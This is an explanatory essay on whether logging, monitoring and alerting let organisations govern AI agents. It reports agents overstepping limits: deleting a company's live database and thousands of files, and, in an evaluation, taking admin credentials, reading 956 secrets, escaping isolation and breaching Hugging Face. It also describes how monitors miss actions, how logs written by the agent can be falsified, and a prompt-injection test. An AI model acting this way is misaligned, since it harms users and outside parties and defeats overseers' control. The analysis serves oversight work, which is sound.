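# Whether visibility into AI agents' actions leads to effective governance

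## What it means to see an agent's actions and to govern them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (the text window in which programmers type commands), a browser or an email account. A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can search files, use login keys and contact outside services itself. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, this is dangerous because a wrong guess by a model with broad access to live systems does damage directly.

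The company that runs an agent for its users, known as the deployer, can normally see and store all of the agent's inputs and outputs. These records don't give the company control by themselves, because they have no effect until a person or program acts on them. Governing an agent means deciding which actions it may take and enforcing that decision while it runs.

### A request to clean up old branches

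Programmers use git to keep parallel versions of a project, called branches. Local branches are stored on a programmer's own machine, and remote branches are stored on a server that the whole team shares. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example, adapted from an internal incident log, in which a user asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches." The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of their names, and issued a command to delete the matches.

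Each of these requests to act on something outside the model, together with its arguments, is a tool call. The ordered record of the whole run is its trace: the user's instruction, the tool calls, the results that came back and, where the deployer keeps it, the model's reasoning. This trace would be short enough to read in a minute, but a reader would have to get to it at the right moment. Listing branches changes nothing, and neither does building a pattern. Until then the user could have ended the run at no cost. The delete command takes branches off a server that colleagues rely on, and Anthropic classes it as irreversible. (A colleague who happens to hold a copy may be able to restore a branch, but nobody can plan on that.)

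The instruction was vague, and the agent read it broadly, though the user may have meant only the local branches. Nothing in the run looks hostile. Trail of Bits' *git-cleanup*, an add-on for Claude Code, handles the same chore more carefully. It sorts local branches into merged ones that are safe to delete, ones that may be related, and active work to keep. It does this before deleting anything, when mistakes are still easy to fix.

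People can have very little time to intervene when an agent acts. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder, Jeremy Crane, as reported in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. In nine seconds, it deleted a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway, through a connection that was unrelated to the task but had permission to delete. The latest backups were in the same volume, and the newest recoverable one was three months old. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted more than 30 hours.

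Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If the agent deleted them at an even rate, more than half were gone within the first minute. Someone watching the screen might have saved some of them, while someone reading the log that evening would have learned exactly which ones were missing.

### Visibility

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. It distinguishes this from explainability, which concerns whether anyone can understand why a system generated a particular output. A deployer can therefore have a complete record of what an agent did without being able to explain why the agent did it.

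They assess three kinds of measure. The first, an agent identifier, tells the other parties to an interaction that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It can be just a line attached to the agent's request to a bank. It can also come with an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the people answerable for it. A bank could refuse requests that lack one.

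Real-time monitoring means examining an agent's activity as it happens, so that the deployer or the provider of a tool can flag bad behaviour and step in. It does not require anyone to store a log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging service's filter, which can delete abusive messages without keeping anyone's chat history. A real-time monitor catches only what it can recognise immediately. It therefore suits breaches of clear rules, such as using a forbidden tool, exceeding a spending cap or leaking sensitive data.

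Activity logs record some or all of an agent's inputs and outputs, with detail ranging from brief summaries to full records. They are mainly used to investigate problems after they happen.

Monitoring goes beyond visibility, since the deployer can use it to interrupt the agent. Even so, Chan and colleagues wrote only that a better understanding of the three measures could "help to build a foundation for the governance of AI agents", and they declined to call for immediate adoption. They concluded that visibility "is not by itself sufficient", because people whom an agent harms may understand what it is doing but lack the power to stop it. In a blog summary also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan added a more practical reason: agents will generate a great deal of data, somebody needs a working process for acting on it, and delay could be harmful. Both texts are proposals, written when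 agents still struggled with simple tasks, and neither measures how often visibility leads to action.

### Detecting, preventing, and writing things down

Auditors have long distinguished between preventive and detective controls. In the US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), a preventive control is meant to avoid an unintended event before it occurs. A detective control is meant to discover the event after it has occurred and correct it promptly, and is only as effective as the correction is timely. Under these standards, managers should consider preventive controls first. In the rare cases where they want a preventive control but cannot put it in place, they should strengthen the detective controls and speed them up.

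GAO was writing largely about fraud and improper payments. An agency can sometimes recover an overpayment, but PocketOS could not recover three months of bookings from its backups. GAO's preference for prevention therefore applies at least as strongly to agents when their actions are hard to undo. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, similarly says that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval beforehand.

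An activity log is a detective control, while a block on the delete command is a preventive one. A monitor (any program, model or person that examines traces for unacceptable behaviour) can be either, depending on whether it examines a tool call before or after it runs.

An agent can violate a written policy it has been given, so the policy alone is not a preventive control. PocketOS had, in Crane's words, "explicit safety rules in our project configuration". These rules were text for the model to read, and it issued the deletion anyway. According to Crane, Railway did not require confirmation. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a "confession" listing the principles it had violated. Much of the press coverage focused on this confession, but it is poor evidence of what went wrong. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* warns that asking an agent to justify its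 behaviour after the fact is likely to produce a made-up rationale.

Claude Code's documentation puts the distinction plainly. Permission rules, Anthropic writes there, are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Instructions in the prompt or in a project's instruction file influence what the model attempts and leave unchanged what the surrounding program allows. An "allow" rule lets a tool run without asking, an "ask" rule brings up a request for confirmation, and a "deny" rule blocks the tool. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and Anthropic specifies that the first match decides. If a user denies shell commands that begin with `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files, the program blocks them however good the model's reasons sound. (The rule is also no wider than its pattern, and a script can delete files without using `rm`.)

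A policy rule states which actions are allowed, denied or sent for approval, precisely enough for someone or something to check. "Do nothing destructive" is too vague to check. A more precise rule, described in Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code, blocks `git reset --hard`, `git clean -fd` and a few other named commands when the user did not ask to discard local work. Matching the command names is easy, but deciding whether the user asked takes judgement. In the setting called auto mode, Anthropic leaves that decision to a second model, a classifier that evaluates each action before it runs. The classifier would block the branch deletion described above, because the request was vague and the action destructive. New sessions on several subscription plans have started in auto mode since 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

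Software can enforce rules by checking actions against a fixed pattern or by having a model judge them, and both methods make mistakes. A check's false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags or blocks.

### From record to prevention

For a record to prevent a harmful action, several things have to happen in order. The action has to enter the record. A monitor has to notice it there. The notice has to come while someone can still stop the action, and then someone, or some program, has to stop it. This gives a simple product:

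share prevented = share recorded × share of those noticed × share of those noticed in time × share of those acted on

The probability that a harmful action is acted on in time is P(A) = P(R) × P(N | R) × P(T | N) × P(A | T), where R stands for recorded, N for noticed, T for noticed in time and A for acted on in time. The vertical bar means "given", so each factor after the first is a share of the harmful actions that passed the previous step, not of all harmful actions.

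Suppose, for illustration, that agents attempt 100 harmful actions. The log captures 90 of them, and monitors notice 80% of those, or 72. Half of the notices come in time, which leaves 36, and people or programs act on 70% of these. This prevents about 25 of the 100 actions from taking effect (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25). About 75 still take effect, even though three of the four rates are at least 70%.

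| Invented case | Recorded | Noticed | In time | Acted on | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.252 |
| Complete log | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.280 |
| Complete log, monitors swamped | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.245 |
| Every notice in time | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.504 |

A perfect log adds less than three percentage points here, because recording was already the highest factor. It may add even less, because the factors are conditional and a change in one can change the next. Chan and colleagues point out that more detailed logs take more resources and expertise to analyse. If the extra volume lowers the share that monitors notice from 0.8 to 0.7, the organisation with the complete log prevents slightly less than before. Prevention would double if every notice came in time. Since no factor can exceed 1, the product cannot exceed its smallest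 factor, so while half of the notices come too late, no improvement to the log can raise prevention above one half.

A check that runs before a tool call takes effect always gives notice in time, and if the software refuses the call without waiting for a person, the last factor is also close to 1. Stopping a harmful call then depends on whether the call passes through the check and whether the check recognises it as harmful. This is why the enforcement point, the place in the software where an action can be stopped before it takes effect, matters so much.

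When the last step falls to a person, they need a way to stop the agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* calls this interruptibility and says users should always be able to halt one category of actions (for example, by withdrawing access to financial credentials) or end the run altogether. It also suggests that the deployer and the data centre operator should be able to switch an agent off, in case the user cannot or will not.

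The product is a crude way of locating losses. It counts a deleted branch and a deleted database as one action each. It also requires a distinct harmful action to stop, which does not always exist. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires candidates for a company over a long period. If its choices are biased, each decision may look defensible on its own, with the bias visible only across many decisions.

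### How records can help later

Records may also reduce harm without stopping the action they describe, and this may be most of their value in cases like the hiring agent's.

Records of agents' actions can lead to better rules. GAO counts both dealing with an event and fixing the process that let it happen as corrective action. Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch agents that overstep what the user authorised and agents that misjudge how far an action's effects extend, because it had specific examples of both from internal testing. Such changes benefit only later runs, and they depend on somebody reading the records and rewriting the rules.

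Visibility can also support governance through accountability, because a log can tie an agent's behaviour to choices that a particular user or company made. With an identifier, a regulator who receives complaints about a scam could trace the agent involved and ask its deployer to investigate or shut it down. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane wrote that the company had contacted lawyers and was "documenting everything". Those records may settle who pays for the lost bookings.

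The prospect of being held to account may in turn deter people from causing harm. GAO observes that controls can discourage fraud by making detection and prosecution more likely. OpenAI's white paper similarly argues that users who expect others to trace an agent's harm back to them have a reason not to cause it, and that developers and deployers who expect to answer for an agent have a reason to build stronger controls. The deterrence works on the people who build, deploy and use agents, and only if they believe someone will read the records. The white paper also acknowledges that an agent that helps a hacker develop an attack may harm people who never dealt with the agent and had no chance to ask for its identifier.

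## What agent logs record and what they miss

Nobody can stop, investigate or learn from an unrecorded action. Whether an action is recorded depends on where in the software the deployer collects information and on who writes the record.

### Four layers of observation

The text that goes into and comes out of the model is the easiest thing to record, because the deployer already handles all of it. But a deployer that keeps only the user's request and the final answer misses most of the run. An agent's harness is the software that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and passes messages between its parts. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues, points out that a harness can return a correct, harmless answer after a run that opened files without permission or leaked information to the wrong agent.

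A log of tool calls and their results records the steps between the start and end of an agent's run. Suppose an agent runs `python setup.py` to install some software. The log will contain that command and whatever the script printed, but not what the script did, such as which files it read, which other programs it started, or whether it sent anything over the network. A reader of the log can only infer that the script ran. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) stresses that a shell command in an agent's log does not prove that the corresponding process executed.

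The operating system can supply much of this. Its core, the kernel, handles every request by a program to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine, and administrators can log those requests. For `setup.py`, a kernel log might show that Python opened a file of login keys and then connected to an unfamiliar address, but it would not show why. According to *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same at this layer as a hijacked agent writing malware.

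A kernel log also covers only one machine. When the PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the deletion took place on Railway's computers. A kernel log on the agent's own machine would have recorded a connection to Railway, but probably not the deletion.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, treats a model's written reasoning as a self-report of why it acted, not an observation of the computation behind the action. A model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored memory that it never mentions. Deployers may still want to record the reasoning, because if an agent writes down a plan to delete a database, a monitor has reason to step in before the deletion. But a plan that looks harmless is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

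### Joining the layers

Tool-call logs don't show an action's effects on the system, and kernel logs don't show its purpose, so some researchers collect both and match them. AgentSight does this from outside the agent using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. One program copies the agent's exchanges with the model while the encryption library holds them unencrypted. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections.

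AgentSight then links the two streams in three ways. It tracks which process started which, so that anything a script starts is attributed to the agent. It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response. It also searches the system events that follow for filenames, web addresses and commands from the response. Finally, a second model evaluates whether the actions in the combined trace fit the task.

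To test AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent followed the command and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second model identified an attack with high confidence. The researchers tested only one attack, which they designed themselves, and didn't measure how often the second model flags harmless runs.

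Matching logged commands to processes can also produce errors. ExecWeave links a command to a process only when exactly one observed process fits, and otherwise records no link. If the data is missing the true process but includes one other that fits, ExecWeave can link the command to the wrong process. In a system with several agents, someone may then blame one agent for what another did.

Agent logs can miss short-lived processes. ExecWeave's portable collector, designed to work on several operating systems, checks for processes at intervals, so it can miss those that start and end between checks. When it checked every 20 milliseconds, it caught a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials. When it checked every half second, it never caught that process, and it missed one lasting about a quarter of a second in 17 of 30 trials.

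AgentSight avoids this problem because the kernel reports events as they occur. But according to *Agent-Warden* (2026), AgentSight's design does not specify how to track information that one process writes to a file and an unrelated process later reads. For example, an agent could save customer records to a shared folder, and a nightly backup job could upload them hours later.

### Tracing where each argument came from

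Suppose an agent reads a web page and later sends an email. An ordinary log lists both events in order, but it doesn't show whether the recipient's address came from the user, the web page or the model's guess. If the page contained a planted instruction to forward the user's files, an investigator would need to know where the address came from.

Provenance is a record of where things came from. For a tool call, it shows which message, file or earlier result supplied each argument. Wang and colleagues represent it as a graph whose nodes are either pieces of content, such as a document or an email address, or events, such as a tool call. Labelled links between nodes show, for example, that a call used a file or that a summary came from a document.

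To enforce a rule such as "do not send customer data outside the company" without blocking the email tool entirely, software needs provenance, a record of where data came from. It can then check whether any part of a message derives from the customer database and whether the recipient is an outsider. A search of outgoing messages for customers' names would miss a summary that leaves the names out.

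*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes contracts that give each argument its own minimum level of trust and list of forbidden origins. For example, a deployer could require an email's recipient to come from the user but let the body draw on web pages. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) adds a label showing whether the agent copied a value word for word, derived it from its sources or generated it.

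Copying is easier to detect than influence. If a model reads a confidential report and then writes a vague but revealing sentence, the sentence won't match any text in the report. Wang and colleagues conclude that more detailed logging cannot establish this kind of dependence. One test is to rerun the task without the report and see whether the sentence changes. They would therefore rather spend an audit budget on the ability to replay runs than on logging every word the model produces. However, replay can require many runs. If an agent read 20 documents before sending an email, testing each document's influence might take 20 reruns. A model's output can also vary from run to run, so a single changed result proves little.

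### A log entry that could support a decision

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm's agent summarises documents on a legal matter and emails them. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each outside recipient and attachment before the agent sends anything. The following entry adapts one of the paper's records and adds the task, the sources of the arguments and the effect.

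| Field | Entry | Why a later decision needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | tx-19 | Connects entries about the same email in different logs |
| Agent | doc-agent, version 2.4.1 | Identifies the software that acted |
| Responsible person | The account "alvarez" | Shows on whose behalf it acted |
| Task | Send the document to outside counsel | Shows whether the email belonged to the job |
| Authority at the time | Grant g-5531, which alvarez approved at 10:02:11 for this recipient and file; policy version 3 | Shows what the agent was allowed to do at that moment |
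| Action and arguments | Send email; recipient's address; fingerprint of the attachment | Shows exactly what the agent asked for |
| Sources of the arguments | Address from the user's request; attachment from the matter folder | Shows whether outside content influenced the call |
| Effect | The mail gateway delivered a file with the same fingerprint at 10:02:15 | Shows what happened |

The authority field has to record the permissions the agent had when it acted. Administrators change permissions, so an investigator who had only the current ones could mistake a permitted email for a violation, or the reverse.

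Logs often record an agent's action without its arguments, which are details such as the recipient of an email. Zhao and colleagues examined a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, and found that the draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not its arguments. A log that met only this minimum could show that an agent sent an email but not to whom. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but it also does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

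A log can name a responsible person without showing that this person approved the action. Two days after the email in the table, the agent in the invented case emails a file to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from alvarez's account in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no matching grant. The email violates the policy because the confirmation shows only that someone using the account clicked a button. Even a valid grant would not show whether alvarez understood what the agent was about to send. If several people or programs share the account, the record may not show who sent the confirmation.

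### Actions outside the log

People can download a model and run an agent on their own computer, with no deployer to keep a log. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could notice very large deployments by the computing power they use, but a single agent wouldn't stand out. Inside a company, an employee might connect an unregistered agent to a work email account. The company's logs would then record the agent's messages as the employee's.

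Agents can also start other agents. In 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent, which makes it hard to be sure that stopping the first agent stops the work. System tracing has narrowed this gap. Zheng and colleagues traced six cooperating coding agents and found that some blocked one another by competing for the same files. However, the researchers knew about all six agents in advance. If an agent starts a helper on another company's servers, the helper won't appear in the local record of which process started which.

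The same limit applies to agents that a company buys as a service. The customer can log the requests it sends and the answers it gets back, but the vendor holds the rest. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. They note that several parties hold data about such a process and don't share it. They call for a common format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed.

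A common format would help only if the parties could also tell which of their entries belong together. Zhao and colleagues invented a case in which one email has no reference number and the firm has lost the permission server's log for that hour. Their verdict is "undecidable", because the missing approval may never have existed or may have been recorded only in the lost log. Reporting a violation would therefore be an error.

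### Records that the agent can alter

All this assumes that the entries are accurate. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that in all 16 agent frameworks audited, only the harness wrote the record. If the harness has a fault, or if an agent gains control of it, there is no other record to check its entries against.

*Hearsay* also tested whether readers could spot false records. Models from three vendors and a panel of people read the records of five harnesses on 14 tasks. The readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the researchers' alterations. A plausible diagnosis from a log is therefore weak evidence that the log is accurate.

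Many proposals rely on a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a short fingerprint of the previous one. Editing an old entry breaks the chain, but whoever controls the log can rebuild it undetected unless an outside party holds a copy of a later fingerprint. The chain can reveal later edits, but not whether what the harness originally wrote was true or complete. According to Zhao and colleagues, *Hearsay* found that a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness caught all 28.

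Zhao and colleagues also explain this with a proof. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. If it also sends an unapproved third email and doesn't log it, the log is identical, so nobody who reads only that log can establish that every email had approval. Signatures don't help, because the log passes verification either way. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, accordingly lists completeness as a non-goal.

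The remedy is a second log kept by a system outside the agent's control, such as a mail gateway that every message has to pass through. In the invented case, the gateway records four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log lists three. The mismatch is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't identify who sent the fourth email. The gateway records only the messages that pass through it, so the deployer still has to block other routes.

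These protections were rare in the systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed. They found no established guarantee of tamper-evident traces in the descriptions they reviewed, though they warn that many of the works on tracing and enforcement are preprints that have not been peer reviewed. Whether traces can be trusted became a practical question after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. A LessWrong post whose title begins *the agents used better integrity primitives than their* argues that the investigators' reports cannot prove that the transcripts were complete or that a displayed command was the one that ran.

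### What more logging costs

Measured slowdowns range from negligible to severe.

| Source and workload | Without tracing | With tracing | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: exploring a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues: writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues: compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |
| Wong and Chen: short file and process test | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 409% |
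| Wong and Chen: medium test | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85% |
| Wong and Chen: long test | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62% |

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Zheng and colleagues timed a real coding agent, with three runs per condition, and part of each run was presumably spent waiting for the model. Wong and Chen timed programs that did little except handle files and start processes, and in the shortest test, the time taken to start and stop the collector strongly affected the result. Tracing an ordinary agent probably won't slow it by 400%, but the slowdown may be more than 3% for some tools and workloads.

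ExecWeave also stored 12.4 MiB of records from the 6.7-second test. At that rate, an hour of activity would produce about 6.5 GiB, though few agents would use the disk that heavily for an hour. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call would find the data too expensive to store and process.

People or models then have to read the logs. Models can do this at scale, but running them costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations in model outputs originally added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and saving the expensive analysis for the small share it flagged. Anything the light check misses therefore never gets the expensive analysis. The saving may also not carry over to agent logs, because reading a long agent trace is a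 different task from checking a model's output.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend two other ways to record less data, both from network security. One is sampling, such as recording one data packet in every thousand. This works for estimating traffic but is bad at catching rare events, since a random sample at that rate has a 0.1% chance of including a particular deletion. Deployers can reasonably sample routine file reads, but they need to log every deletion, payment and outgoing message.

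The other way to reduce monitoring is to match it to risk, so that an agent checking loan applications gets more scrutiny than one summarising meeting notes. This requires the deployer to judge the risk correctly beforehand. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, which most people would have rated low-risk. Deployers would do better to rate risk by what an agent's credentials allow it to do than by its assigned task.

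### Privacy and power

There are reasons besides cost to limit logging. Chan and colleagues observe that if agents act for people in much of daily life, information about the agents amounts to information about the people. Agents may also be easier to watch than humans because their activity passes through a central deployer, and governments or deployers could abuse this access for surveillance. Logs are also worth stealing because, as Wong and Chen note, a full record can contain prompts, source code, passwords and file contents.

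Chan and colleagues propose collecting data in proportion to risk and giving each reader only the access they need. A regulator might see only totals, or records with names removed, and have to show a compelling need before seeing an identified user's log. To keep deployers from controlling all the data, they suggest that it might help to use decentralised storage or data trusts, in which users or their accountable representatives decide who may use the data. They haven't tested this, and it would require investigators to request data from more parties.

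Keeping logs only briefly limits what a thief or a government could obtain. When Chan and colleagues wrote, Google kept logs for only 72 hours under one of its arrangements for customers who wanted no logging. That might be long enough to investigate a deleted database, but not an agent's hiring decisions if their bias becomes visible only over many months.

Redaction has a similar drawback, because the removed material may be what an auditor needs to check. Wang and colleagues suggest that a deployer could sign only the structure of a trace, meaning its events, links and order. An auditor could then detect deletions without reading the contents. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents by default and lets the operator disclose individual events.

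A deployer can also design the log around the rule it has to check. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only the fields the rule requires. In the email case, the gateway needs to record only the recipient, the time and the attachment's fingerprint. These are enough to confirm that the agent sent the approved file, so the gateway doesn't need to keep a copy.

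## How an alert leads to a decision, or fails to

On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries the same network port on many machines to see which will answer. Staff traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents taking this test, but they had used Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, to exchange messages and reach other machines.

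The monitoring worked and the staff diagnosed the problem correctly, but the on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents had obtained administrator credentials for the server the day before that advice. Responders found the unauthorised account only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had made the server unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents reached the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

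Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The June alert was one of the signs OpenAI failed to act on. Stopping that run might not have prevented the breach, since later runs carried it out through a different flaw. But it might have drawn the attention of the leaders responsible for incident response to the message board. By OpenAI's account, they did not yet understand the board's significance.

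### Who can stop the agent

After a monitor flags something, someone has to rate its severity, review the trace and decide whether to pause the agent, revoke its access or dismiss the alert. Someone without the authority for one of these steps can only pass the alert along.

| Step | Question to settle | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Does this action or run need attention? | Access to the trace and, for a check that runs beforehand, power to hold the action |
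| Severity rating | How soon must someone look? | Power to wake on-call staff and to raise a rating without asking |
| Review | What did the agent do, and was it allowed? | Access to the full trace, including private contents, and to the user who gave the task |
| Pause | Should the run stop now? | Power to stop another team's agent without that team's consent |
| Revocation | Which keys and accounts must stop working? | Control of the systems that issued them, some of which belong to outside vendors |
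| Dismissal | Is it safe to close the alert? | Power to close it, with a recorded reason, and for others to reopen it |
| Restart | May the agent run again? | Independence from the team that wants the run's results |

Pausing agents is easy to confuse with revoking their access. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about unusual requests involving identities and permissions. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud store, took full control of a host machine and created an administrator account. Stopping the runs did not revoke any of that access. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

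Someone deciding whether to pause an agent is rarely certain that an alert is real, and doesn't need to be. If p is the probability that the alert is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent and C the harm that it would cause, then pausing is worthwhile when p × H > C, or p > C/H. If H is 100 times C, pausing is worthwhile when the alert is more than 1% likely to be real. On 27 June, the staff already knew that the activity was real. If they weighed the two harms at all, they must have thought that the activity would do very little harm or that stopping an evaluation would do a great deal.

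By default, OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment themselves. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software to terminate an evaluation when nobody answers the page. Under the 30-minute rule, a severe alert at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause at around 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. However, the rule would have helped only if someone had rated that alert as severe, and unusual permission requests might not have looked severe at the time.

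OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. It makes sense to let many people pause activity but only a few approve a restart, because a mistaken restart can repeat the incident, while a mistaken pause wastes some computing time.

Many companies haven't even decided who is responsible for monitoring their AI. Cisco's *2026 Splunk State of Observability* surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering professionals, and 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 42% said their main difficulty in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it. Mark Woods, a Splunk executive, said that no one takes responsibility for observing agents when everyone shares it.

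Cisco owns Splunk, which sells a product for monitoring AI agents (Li, 2026, *Splunk Observability Update (Q1 2026)*), so the company benefits if readers conclude that their monitoring is inadequate. The survey also covers AI in general, not just agents, and records what staff believe about their employers, not how those employers handled actual alerts. Still, the finding about ownership is plausible, because agents involve software, infrastructure and security teams.

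### Why most alerts are false

Even a team with clear authority has to find the real alerts among the false ones. Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates Anthropic measured for its auto mode classifier. The monitor would catch 83 harmful actions and flag about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alerts would be real.

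In general, if h is the share of actions that are harmful, m the false-negative rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

When harm is this rare, catching more of it barely raises the share of alerts that are real. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would raise that share only from 2.0% to 2.4%. If the monitor still caught 83, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, roughly one-fiftieth of the original rate, for half the alerts to be real. The share also depends heavily on h, which nobody knows in advance. If 1,000 in a million actions were harmful, 17% of alerts would be real, but if only ten were, 0.2% would be.

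At five minutes each, reviewing about 4,080 alerts would take 340 hours, or a full day's work for more than 40 people. The reviewers would see 48 false alarms for every correct alert. Correct alerts end up dismissed because a reviewer who dismissed everything unread would be right 98% of the time.

Srikumar and Nguyen point to the same problem in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of those in security operations centres report burnout. They add that agents need reviewers with different skills. When a monitor flags a bank's agent for refusing a customer, the reviewer has to judge whether the refusal was defensible or discriminatory. That probably takes someone who knows banking rules rather than someone trained only to sort security alerts, and either may need more than five minutes.

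### What severity tiers and second checks change

A severity tier sets how quickly someone must review an alert. Suppose the company's rating system puts 80% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones in its top tier. That tier would hold about 66 real alerts and 400 false ones, so 14% would be real. Reviewing them all would take about 39 hours of work a day, which five people could manage. The other 17 real alerts would be in lower tiers, and reviewers might reach them too late to act.

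Alert tiers work only if the rating reflects both how bad the action would be and how likely it is to be happening. A 2% chance that an agent is deleting a live database deserves attention before a near-certainty that it has deleted a temporary file. The rating also requires judgement about what the agent was doing. In one case from OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents, an automated process sent a model hundreds of requests for the time. The model began replying with text written as if by a user, including an instruction to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI judged this to be closer to extreme confusion than to a serious attempt to hijack whoever was sending the requests. Some readers disagreed and thought the model was trying to make the questions stop.

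A second check can re-examine what the first one flagged. In Anthropic's classifier, a fast filter with a false-positive rate of 8.5% and a false-negative rate of 6.6% passes its flags to a slower check that reasons about them. The table applies these rates to the same million actions. Its last row adds a hypothetical third monitor, with a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a false-negative rate of 17%, whose errors are independent of the other two's.

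| Checks | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93 | 84,992 | 0.1% | 7 |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | 17 |
| Both, then an unrelated monitor | 69 | 16 | 81% | 31 |

The slower check removes about 81,000 false alarms but also ten real ones. That looks worthwhile, though Anthropic estimated the miss rates from only 52 harmful actions, so the loss could be noticeably larger or smaller. The last row understates the false alarms, because models that read the same trace tend to flag the same harmless things. A third monitor would probably leave many more than 16.

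A system can also wait for repeated alerts before involving a person. Auto mode normally returns a blocked action to the agent, which tries another approach, so most blocks never reach a person. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total in a session, Anthropic's software stops the agent and asks a person to take over, or ends the process if no one is available. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, three given harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. In practice false alarms cluster, because an agent may retry the same harmless command, but a run of blocks is still much stronger evidence of a real problem than a single block.

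### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described its monitoring system in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model. It read everything an agent had seen and done, including tool calls and written reasoning, and covered 99.9% of the traffic from coding agents that OpenAI staff used. Most of the remainder came from custom or local set-ups. The system sent more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes.

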